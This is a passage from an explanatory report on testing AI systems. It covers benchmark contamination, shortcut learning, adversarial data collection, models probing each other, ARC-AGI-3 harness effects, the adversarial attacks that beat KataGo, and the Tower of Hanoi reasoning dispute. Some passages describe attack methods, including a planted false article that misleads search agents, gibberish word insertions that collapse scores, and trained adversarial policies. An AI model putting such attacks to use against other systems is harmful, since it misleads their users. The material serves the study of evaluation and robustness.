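It is less clear which shortcut the agents were using. Shah and Ozgur suspect that the agents trust whatever comes first, but they always planted the false article first. An agent that believed any detailed article claiming to correct a popular error would have failed in the same way. Planting the same article in tenth place would help separate the two explanations. The experiment used only models from 2024 or 2025, so it doesn't show whether newer agents fall for the same trick.

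### New versions of old problems

If a public benchmark was in a model's training data, the model may take the shortcut of recalling the answers. Builders can prevent this by writing questions the model can't have seen. The best-known case is GSM8K, a set of school math problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, and kept them private. A lower score on the new problems would mean little if they were harder, so the researchers checked for this. They showed annotators five problems, one of them new, and asked which was the odd one out. The annotators were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other annotators solved as many problems as they could in fifteen minutes and averaged 4.1 old ones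 and 4.4 new ones.

Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, but the leading models of 2024 did about equally well on the old and new problems. Even the models with large drops weren't just repeating memorized answers. Microsoft's small Phi-2 did 6% worse but still solved more than half of the new problems. Memorization explained only part of its score, so neither "competent" nor "imitator" describes it well.

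In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems with blanks, then filled in each problem in 50 different ways. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was in the upper part of the range of scores on the variants, as one would expect if the models had seen the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o.

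The models' scores also varied between sets of variants, by more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma2-9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but a model that made careless mistakes on a random fifth of problems would vary at least as much between sets of 100. The spread therefore shows that the model is unreliable but gives little evidence of why.

Mirzadeh and colleagues saw the largest drops, of up to 65%, with a trap closer to Jia and Liang's. They added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, such as mentioning in a problem about counting kiwis that five of them were a bit smaller than average. They hypothesised that language models of the time couldn't reason logically and were copying steps from their training data. But GPT-4o's score barely fell on renumbered problems, which fits poorly with simple copying of old solutions,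 though the added clause did expose a real weakness.

More recent tests edit problems to distinguish between possible explanations for a model's correct answers. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) starts with problems that a model gets right without writing out its reasoning, and changes one number in each. A model that has memorised the problem may repeat the old answer, which is stronger evidence of memorisation than an ordinary mistake because the tester predicted it. A second version rewords the problem without changing its meaning, so the answer should stay the same.

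*Beyond Compression* (2026) combines several such edits. It presents each of 100 competition problems in its original form, in three rewordings, with three new sets of numbers and in five other languages. A model that fails only on the rewordings has probably learned the text, and one that fails only on the new numbers may have learned the answer. *ReverseMath* (2026) reverses problems so that the original answer becomes part of the question and the model has to find something the original problem gave. Models sometimes gave the original answer even though it was no longer correct. The paper calls its evidence of memorisation suggestive, because confirming it would require access to the training data.

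Small models still show strong signs of having seen GSM8K. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied a test for memorised text to four of them. Falcon3-3B scored 78.1%, while the older Pythia-1.4B scored 1.3%. Every model scored 0% after a minimal change to the wording of the problems. This is good evidence that the models had memorised the text, but it doesn't show that they couldn't have solved the problems without memorising them.

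School problems are now too easy to reveal much about the strongest models, so builders have moved to new research. *EternalMath* (2026) makes its problems from recently published mathematics papers. Giving leading models such as GPT-5.2 a tool for running code raised a typical score only from 49.4% to 51.6%. *EternalMath* also compares problems from papers published before and after the models' training data ended, and concludes that widespread memorisation can't explain the results. A model that solves about half of these problems is far from covering the whole range, but it must be doing much more than recalling answers.

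### Shortcuts in the test itself

An adversarial benchmark can contain shortcuts of its own. Xu and Guan (2026) describe in *SILICA* how this happened to their benchmark, which was meant to test whether a model knows when the evidence settles a question. The model reads a few facts about an invented language, then must answer a question if those facts determine the answer and abstain if they don't.

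In the first design, a simple rule reached 93.05% accuracy in deciding whether to answer or abstain. The rule used only the kind of question and the amount of evidence, not its content. Xu and Guan fixed this, but in the second design every answer could be predicted from the number of languages still compatible with the evidence. A model could therefore have passed either version without the competence being tested.

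The third design, which they released, again relies on pairs. In one example, the model starts with 128 possible languages, and three dictionary entries reduce them to 16. The word *helu* means "fox" in all 16, so the model should answer a question about its meaning. Eight of the 16 put the subject first and eight put the verb first, so the model should decline a question about word order. Every item leaves exactly 16 languages, and the same evidence always comes with one question to answer and one to decline. A rule based only on the evidence, or only on the number of languages left, is therefore right exactly half the time.

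Xu and Guan then tried to beat their own test with fixed rules and with simple programs trained to predict the answer from words and letters. All scored exactly 50%. They checked the items with a program rather than with people. The program read only the text given to the models, and it solved all 12,288 items.

Each model in the main experiment, where the largest had 32 billion parameters, answered at most two percentage points more often when the evidence settled the question than when it didn't. A much larger Qwen model that could write out its reasoning did better, but it got all eight items right in only 11 of 192 groups of related items, and in none with its reasoning switched off.

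Testers often look for such flaws by hiding part of each question. McCoy and colleagues mention earlier studies in which programs that saw only the second sentence of each pair did far better than chance on the ordinary inference benchmarks. A program can't judge whether one sentence follows from another it hasn't seen, so the second sentences must have contained clues to the answers. Even if a program does no better than chance, there may be clues it was too simple to use, so Xu and Guan claim to have ruled out only the kinds of shortcut they checked for.

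### Shortcuts nobody has thought of

Benchmark builders can miss a shortcut they haven't guessed, like the teacher who guessed wrongly about the times table. McCoy and colleagues had to guess that BERT might be matching words before they could write questions to catch it.

Jia and Liang trained a system on paragraphs that already contained misleading sentences, and its score on their test rose from 34.8 to 70.4, close to its score on ordinary paragraphs. When they moved the misleading sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used different false answers, the score fell to 39.2. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject a few familiar names, which the original test alone would not have revealed.

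McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentence pairs like those in HANS to BERT's training, after which it scored 100% on the test. They then repeated the training without some types of item and tested BERT on the missing types. Sometimes the training carried over to them. But when they left out passive sentences with the answer yes and kept those with the answer no, BERT's score on the missing type fell from 100% to 0%. It had probably replaced one shortcut, answering yes when the words match, with another, answering no to passive sentences.

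Builders can improve their guesses by being systematic. In CheckList, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, testers list the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation or names, and write three kinds of test for each. The first kind consists of very simple questions. The second makes changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one person's name with another. The third makes changes that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding a complaint to a hotel review shouldn't make a system rate it as more positive. In an experiment with developers of language software, those who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't.

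People write the list of abilities and may leave something out. Jia and Liang also tried a method that depends less on guessing. A program added ten words to the paragraph, replaced them one at a time and kept the replacements that most harmed the system's answer. The added words were usually gibberish, but they cut the average score of four systems from 75.7 to 6.7, far lower than the carefully written sentences had. The method could take thousands of attempts for a single question.

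## How many attempts does it take to find a failure?

In 2019, paid online workers with no special training could often find a mistake in a leading language model within a few minutes. They typed a sentence, saw the model's answer and tried again, without knowing what shortcut the model relied on. After researchers retrained the models on these mistakes, finding new ones took longer, but the models still failed on new questions of the same general kind.

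### Fooling a live model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used the same task as HANS, in which a system decides whether one text guarantees that another is true. Each worker received a short passage and a target answer of "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither. The worker had to write a sentence for which the target answer was right but the model would choose a different one. After each attempt, the worker saw the probability the model gave each answer. If the model was right, the worker could try again, up to five times per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds.

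One passage was a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote, "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." This follows from the story, but the model labeled it "neither". The worker guessed that the word "believed" made the sentence look uncertain.

Other workers then checked the answer without the model's help. If they agreed with the writer, this confirmed the failure and the writer earned a bonus. After each round, the researchers added the new items to the training data, trained stronger models and had the workers attack those.

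| Round | Models under attack | Attempts per passage, average (median) | Minutes per confirmed failure, average (median) | Share of all items that were confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 3.4 (2) | 3.3 (2.1) | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa models, trained on items from round 1 | 6.4 (4) | 5.9 (3.2) | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa models, trained on items from rounds 1 and 2 | 6.4 (4) | 4.7 (2.6) | 8.6% |
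| 3, Wikipedia passages only | The same | 7.4 (5) | 5.6 (3.2) | 6.9% |

The table counts attempts up to the first apparent failure or the limit of five or ten. Some passages produced no failure, and checkers rejected some reported failures. Including these cases, writers produced about five and a half items for each confirmed failure in round 1 and about twelve in each later round.

Retraining doesn't fully explain the jump after round 1. RoBERTa was a stronger model than BERT and had extra training data from elsewhere, and raising the limit from five attempts to ten would have increased the average anyway. The Wikipedia passages in rounds 2 and 3 give a cleaner comparison, because the kind of model and the limit stayed the same. Confirmed failures fell from 8.1% to 6.9% of items, a modest improvement after training on another 45,000 items.

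The workers were also less efficient than their few minutes per failure might suggest. BERT got about 13% of ordinary MNLI items wrong and RoBERTa about 9%, so a tester who gave them ordinary questions would have seen mistakes about as often as the workers did. The comparison is rough, because some ordinary items have doubtful answers and nobody rechecked the models' mistakes on them. But it suggests that people who don't know the shortcut may need about as many probes as random sampling does. The workers did, however, find harder questions, including many that other models also got wrong.

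### What the number depends on

Checking greatly reduces the number of failures counted. In round 1, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of items, but the checkers confirmed only about three-fifths of these as failures. In rounds 2 and 3 they confirmed about half. Unconfirmed disagreements stayed at 9% to 11% of all items written, while confirmed failures fell by more than half. As a model improves, a larger share of its apparent mistakes are therefore mistakes by the people testing it.

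Seeing the model's answers also helps writers find failures. A writer who sees the probability of the right answer fall from 99% to 60% knows that the last change of wording is worth pursuing, even though the model still got the item right. The workers could therefore discover a shortcut by trial and error. In the later rounds, the researchers made this harder by picking a model at random from several for each attempt, so a trick that worked on only one model was less useful.

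The interrogators' skill and pay probably matter as well, but the experiments don't separate their effects. Nie and colleagues raised the pay as the rounds became harder. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, introduced a website where anyone could attack models in this way, and predicted that expert linguists would find failures more often than ordinary workers. They reported these results for the first four tasks:

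| Task for the model | Items | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one text guarantees another | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Find the answer to a question in a passage | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Decide whether a text is positive, negative or neutral | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Decide whether a text is hateful | 41,255 | 43.9% |

The highest rate came from the hate speech project, which hired and trained analysts instead of using online workers. That fits the prediction, but Kiela and colleagues warn that the rates may not be comparable because the models and the screens differed. The first figure, 33.2%, presumably covers only newer items, since about 169,000 of the 170,294 items appear to come from *Adversarial NLI*, where fewer than 10% were confirmed failures.

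Kiela and colleagues put the cost of creating and checking an *Adversarial NLI* item at about $1, compared with $0.64 for an ordinary MNLI item. If every item cost $1, each confirmed failure cost about $10.

### Why a repair can leave the weakness in place

If the teacher tells the pupil who memorised the times table that 13 × 17 is 221, the pupil can memorise that answer too, but asking for 14 × 17 will still show that they can't multiply. Retraining a model on its mistakes can have the same result, because many narrow rules give the right answers to those items and the training can push the model towards any of them.

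Testers can check a repair by writing new probes after it. Nie and colleagues' results allow this check for BERT, because workers attacked it only in round 1. The tests for later rounds contain items that fooled RoBERTa, so they weren't selected for BERT's errors.

| Added to BERT's training | Score on round 1 test | Score on round 2 test | Score on round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
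| Items from round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Items from rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Items from all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

BERT scored 0% on the round 1 test because the test was built from items it had got wrong. Guessing would score 33%. Each time the researchers added a round's items to the training, BERT's score on that round's test rose by at least 12 percentage points, but its score on later rounds' tests rose by about four points at most. After training on items from the first two rounds, it still scored at about the level of guessing on the third. This may be partly because round 3 added news, fiction and other new kinds of text.

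Even the improvement within a round may not come from better reading. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on data from all three rounds, using only the sentences the workers had written, without the passages. It scored 46.3% on the round 2 test and 42.8% on round 3. A model that was also given the passages scored 48.9% and 44.4%. Most of the models' gains in those rounds could have come from clues in the workers' wording. In round 1 the passages helped much more, raising the score from 49.7% to 73.8%.

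Repairs don't always fail this way. In the hate speech project, analysts attacked the model over four rounds. In the last three, they also edited about half of the items slightly so that the correct answer was reversed. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a set of tests written by other researchers, which makes this score better evidence than a high score on the project's own items.

Kiela and colleagues also warn that progress can be cyclical. If interrogators concentrate on one weakness, a model trained on their items may lose the ability to handle an older one. They recommend testing each new model on the items from every earlier round as well as the latest.

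### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Three rounds of adversarial training may fix individual failures without making a model competent, so Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran twenty in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make this feasible, they used only ten paragraphs, and workers wrote 550 sentences about them in each round.

One group of workers wrote sentences to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. A second group tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote sentences without seeing any model. The share of sentences that fooled the unchanging model stayed roughly constant, while the share that fooled the retrained model fell. The workers trying to fool the retrained model had to keep finding new kinds of mistakes.

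For a fresh test, the researchers and five outside experts wrote about 1,000 questions on the same paragraphs without using a model to choose them. During the first four rounds, training on the ordinary sentences gave the best results. By the end, the model trained on attacks against its own updated versions made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. After about 700 training sentences per paragraph, it scored 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. Each attack sentence cost about twice as much to collect as an ordinary one.

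These gains were on questions the model hadn't seen, so it had done more than memorise corrections. But they were limited to questions about the ten paragraphs. On HANS and ordinary MNLI items, the model did about as well as it had before the twenty rounds.

### Models as interrogators

Writing attacks by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using models. *Dynatask* (2022) mentions a project on the Dynabench site in which a language model helped people write attacks. Chen, Zhang and Zhai went further in *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2026) and had models question each other.

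Fifty-two models competed in twenty runs of a knockout tournament named after the television series *Squid Game*. In the stage called marbles, one model could ask another any question. The questioner won a chip if the other model answered wrongly and lost one if it answered correctly. The questioner saw the result of each turn and could change its approach, for up to twenty turns.

The questions barely separated the strongest models, and on average 91.3% of the models that reached this stage survived it. Three earlier stages had already eliminated about four-fifths of the models, so the remaining ones were probably similar in strength. The format also affected survival, since exactly half of the models were eliminated when the researchers ran marbles first in a smaller trial. But nearly all of the models were better at answering questions than at asking ones their opponents got wrong.

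The models asked mostly about facts, which may explain the result. Models that learned from similar texts are likely to know many of the same facts, and a missed fact reveals little about how a model produced its other answers. Someone checking whether a model relies on a shortcut would ask several related questions, changing one detail at a time. The tournament allowed this but gave models little reason to do it, because they earned chips for individual wrong answers and nothing for finding a pattern.

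Chen and colleagues report success rates but not the cost of each failure. At one cent per question, 1,000 questions from a model would cost $10 and reveal, on average, one instance of a flaw that affects one question in 1,000. A confirmed failure in *Adversarial NLI* may have cost about the same, although failures there were around a hundred times as common.

Checking the answers would then take the most work. If the program that marks them is wrong about one question in 100, those 1,000 questions will produce about ten false alarms along with the one real failure. Someone has to find the real one, and for difficult questions that may take an expert much longer than the minutes a worker spent on a sentence about a goose. Automated search therefore takes the least work where a computer can check the answers reliably, as it can when a model writes a program or plays a game.

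### How long ARC-AGI-3 lasted

ARC-AGI-3 gives models something like an interrogator's job, because they have to discover unknown rules with as few probes as possible. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released this set of simple puzzle games in March 2026. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how much work it took to build a test that people could pass and models couldn't. The foundation recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 people at 414 candidate games, and kept 135 games. Ten people tried each game, and at least two had to finish every level on their first attempt. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, not that each person solved every game.

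The score depends on whether a model finishes each level and how many actions it takes. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets 1% for a level, because the scoring divides the baseline's actions by the model's and squares the result. Later levels count for more. A model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, using five times as many actions as the baseline, would score about 0.3%. In March the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so they were making hardly any progress beyond the easiest levels.

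By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and 62.7% in another. In November, its successor became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) lists the newest models' scores in both setups.

| Model | Standard setup | Company's own adapter |
|---|---|---|
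| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | Not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | Not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not listed |

With the adapter, the test stopped separating the best model from people after about half a year. Its predecessors lasted longer. The first ARC-AGI test, a set of static puzzles from 2019, remained difficult until 2024. The second came out in March 2025, and the winning entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on its private puzzles.

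The foundation suspected that the earlier tests had become less useful partly because companies had trained models on similar puzzles. A company can have a model invent millions of these puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. During one check, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour for each number in a puzzle, although its instructions hadn't mentioned ARC-AGI or the colours. The foundation therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately different from the 25 public ones. Training on similar games may still help, but a model can't pass by remembering solutions, because it has never seen the private games.

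GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan. The models that asked each other trivia in the Squid Game tournament were older, so their results probably understate how well current models could search for another system's weaknesses. But searching is easier in a game, because the game shows the result of every action.

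### What the gap between the setups means

The same model produces the moves in both setups, but the setups differ in what information it keeps from one move to the next. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses the record when it grows too long.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes Astra's score to this surrounding software, or harness. Her best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, far above its 62.7% in the standard setup at maximum effort. She also notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher figure for Astra.

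The comparison was unfair, but the headline is overstated. A player who hasn't worked out a game's rules can't solve it with memory alone, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter contains advice about the games. The adapter also can't explain why scores in the standard setup rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about nine months.

A harness can contain part of the solution, though. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. They had supplied a strategy that suited only some games. OpenAI's adapter raised Astra's score to nearly full marks across the private games, as one would expect if forgetting had been holding it back in many of them.

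Earlier evidence supported the same conclusion. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and compressing the record tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With both settings on, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) gave an openly available model files for recording the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out. Running offline on a single graphics card, the system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

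The standard setup is useful for comparing models from different companies because each gets the same minimal help. It is less suitable for comparing models with people, who could remember their reasoning from one move to the next when they played the games. The 99.9% is therefore better evidence of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. Its performance would probably be closer to the 62.7% in software that discards its reasoning between steps.

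## When does a failure show that the competence is missing?

Enough probing finds failures in nearly any system, and in people too. The three linguists who took the HANS reading test got about 3% of it wrong, although they could read. In 1991, some judges mistook a Shakespeare enthusiast for a machine because she knew so much. A wrong answer can come from a missing ability, a slip, an unclear question or a lack of room to finish. The tester has to work out which, and this is hard when a system does excellently on almost everything it is asked but fails badly on one small part.

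### How a weak player beat KataGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, which learned by playing against itself, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. Before each move, it can search possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it considers. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

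Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. Their attacker repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict KataGo's response, but had no access to the network's weights.

The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained another attacker.

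The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Against the ordinary version of KataGo, the attacker won 72% of the time even when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

This attacker is bad enough at Go that human amateurs beat it. Yet human experts who studied its games learned the ring trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs. Finding the weakness took up to 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, or about six years on a single graphics card, but once it was known, a person could demonstrate it in one game.

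### Repairs that didn't hold

KataGo's developer began adding hand-written ring positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and tried two more. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining KataGo to resist it. They then trained new attackers against the repaired programs.

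| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions added to training (2023 version) | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions added to training (2023 version) | A trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions added to training (2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
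| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring from a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

After nine rounds of retraining, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the attacks it had trained on. But a newly trained attacker could still beat it, and training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing used to train the repaired program. BERT's retraining had the same weakness, since it fixed the examples more than the fault behind them. KataGo's repairs helped somewhat, because the new attackers won less often when it searched more.

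For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program on a different kind of neural network. Ring attacks also beat this program, so the original network design wasn't the cause. The team now suspects self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to deal with such rings.

One interpretation is that KataGo lacks the concept of a ring. The successful rings differ in size, position and what they enclose. People find these differences subtle and no harder to handle, and they can easily explain to a novice how to defend. KataGo had to learn each variation separately, whereas someone with the concept would recognise a new ring.

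On the other reading, KataGo is competent and has a rare blind spot. It beats professionals, and the attacker loses to amateurs, so the attacker isn't beating KataGo by playing better Go. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, so the ring must come up very rarely in ordinary games.

KataGo is far better than any person at judging most other positions, even though it can't reliably judge ring-shaped groups. This weakness hardly matters to the claim that it will beat strong players who play normally, but it makes the claim that it will beat anyone who wants to win false. A position that would turn up by chance once in thousands of games can turn up in every game against an opponent who knows about it.

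### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

KataGo's failures were easy to recognise because it lost. In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether some wrong answers from language models were failures at all. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles. They could make each puzzle longer without changing its rules.

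The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and they failed every time when there were more. As the puzzles approached this size, the models also wrote less working, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked reasoning that generalises, and suggested that current approaches "may be encountering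 fundamental barriers".

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a paper mostly written by the AI model Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that some of the test items were impossible. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the models were given a score of zero for not finding one.

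Lawsen also argued that, on the Tower of Hanoi, the models reached their output limit or stopped early to avoid reaching it. Some stopped partway and wrote that the pattern continued. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

The River Crossing objection is right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those items from a revised version of their paper. They kept their conclusion about the puzzle because the models had mostly failed with three or more pairs, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

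The objection that the models ran out of room is weaker. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, so the 255 moves for eight disks need about 2,550 tokens. The models could write 64,000. Lawsen accepts that the failures began well below the limit and suggests that the models stopped early to save space. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40, and stopping early doesn't explain a wrong move.

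The program is good evidence that the models knew the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi. They may have recalled the program, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. But they had also failed when the prompt contained the method, so they seem to have had trouble carrying it out.

### How small slips add up

A steady rate of mistakes on single moves can cause a sudden collapse. One wrong move ruins the solution, so the chance of success shrinks with every extra move, just as the chance of passing every random probe shrinks as probes are added.

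| Disks | Moves | Chance of success if 99% of moves are right | Chance of success if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

In the third column, the model goes from usually succeeding to almost never succeeding within three disks, even though it is equally good at every move. A tester who saw only the final scores might think the model had reached the limit of its understanding.

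A steady rate of slips doesn't fully explain the results, however. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 95% of the five-disk puzzles, then at the same rate of slips per move it would have solved about 66% of the eight-disk ones, but it solved hardly any. Each move must have become harder as the puzzle grew. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the model made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten, which a steady rate wouldn't explain.

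Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position already reached, so the model never had to write a long answer. It still failed at around eight disks. On River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take up to 200 moves, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution alone is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

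Later studies confirmed the narrow finding. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only the Tower of Hanoi, to avoid the disputed puzzles, and again put the limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 at about seven or eight disks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of collapse, but it too tested models from 2025. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy and asks for the new position after every move, so a tester can tell whether a model chose a bad move or lost track of the disks.

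The broad conclusion has held up less well. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish almost every level of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games when its software preserved its earlier reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with a fundamental barrier to solving new puzzles, though it doesn't show that the model could write out 255 moves without a mistake.

Much of the dispute is about which ability the puzzles were supposed to test. Lawsen thinks a model that can write a correct program has solved the Tower of Hanoi, and that typing out the moves is clerical work. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know whether models could follow a long procedure themselves. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a maths exam. Both abilities are reasonable to test, and the models of 2025 could write the program but could not follow the long procedure themselves.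 Neither result could settle whether the models could reason, because "reasoning" is too vague a term.

### Checking what a failure means

A good first step is to test people and models under the same conditions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a comparison that went wrong because the conditions differed. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

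Shojaee and colleagues reported no human scores. Many adults who understand the Tower of Hanoi would probably lose their place during 255 moves if they had no disks to look at. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. An example is excusing a person's grammatical slips as tiredness but treating a model's slips as proof that it doesn't know the grammar.

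It also helps to check whether the failures have something in common. Careless slips should be scattered, while a shortcut produces wrong answers of one kind. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 correctly decoded messages written in a simple code 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. The decoding steps were the same, so GPT-4 must have been partly guessing at a plausible message. People do something similar when they miss a typo in a predictable sentence, though a gap this large suggests that GPT-4 relied on guessing much more than people do. Newer reasoning models do far better at the task, but likely messages are still easier for them.

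A tester who suspects that an obstacle is causing a failure can remove it and see whether the failure disappears. Some models could name a celebrity's parent but couldn't name the celebrity when given the parent. Van Duijn and colleagues report that the same models had no difficulty when both facts were in the prompt. The models could therefore reverse a relationship, and the failure came from how training had stored the fact.

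A model can also fail because it has too little time to think. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It was told that somebody making lamps put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars, and it had to say what was too big. After a few repetitions it preferred the wrong answer, "jars", but after more it preferred the right one, "glow sticks". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that even very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3, couldn't carry out more than about six steps of a simple task in one reply without written working. A tester who allowed no working would have badly underestimated them.

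Repeated attempts can separate an unreliable ability from a missing one, provided that guessing is unlikely to succeed. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. If its attempts were independent, it would solve the puzzle at least once in ten tries about 87% of the time. Guessing would almost never produce 255 correct moves, so one success shows that the model can sometimes solve the puzzle. On a yes-or-no question, guessing produces at least one right answer in two attempts 75% of the time, so a second attempt proves little.

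Giving KataGo more search is like giving it a second attempt at the same position. More search helped, but even ten million visits per move didn't remove the weakness. This supports the view that KataGo misjudges rings and doesn't fail only because it searches too little.

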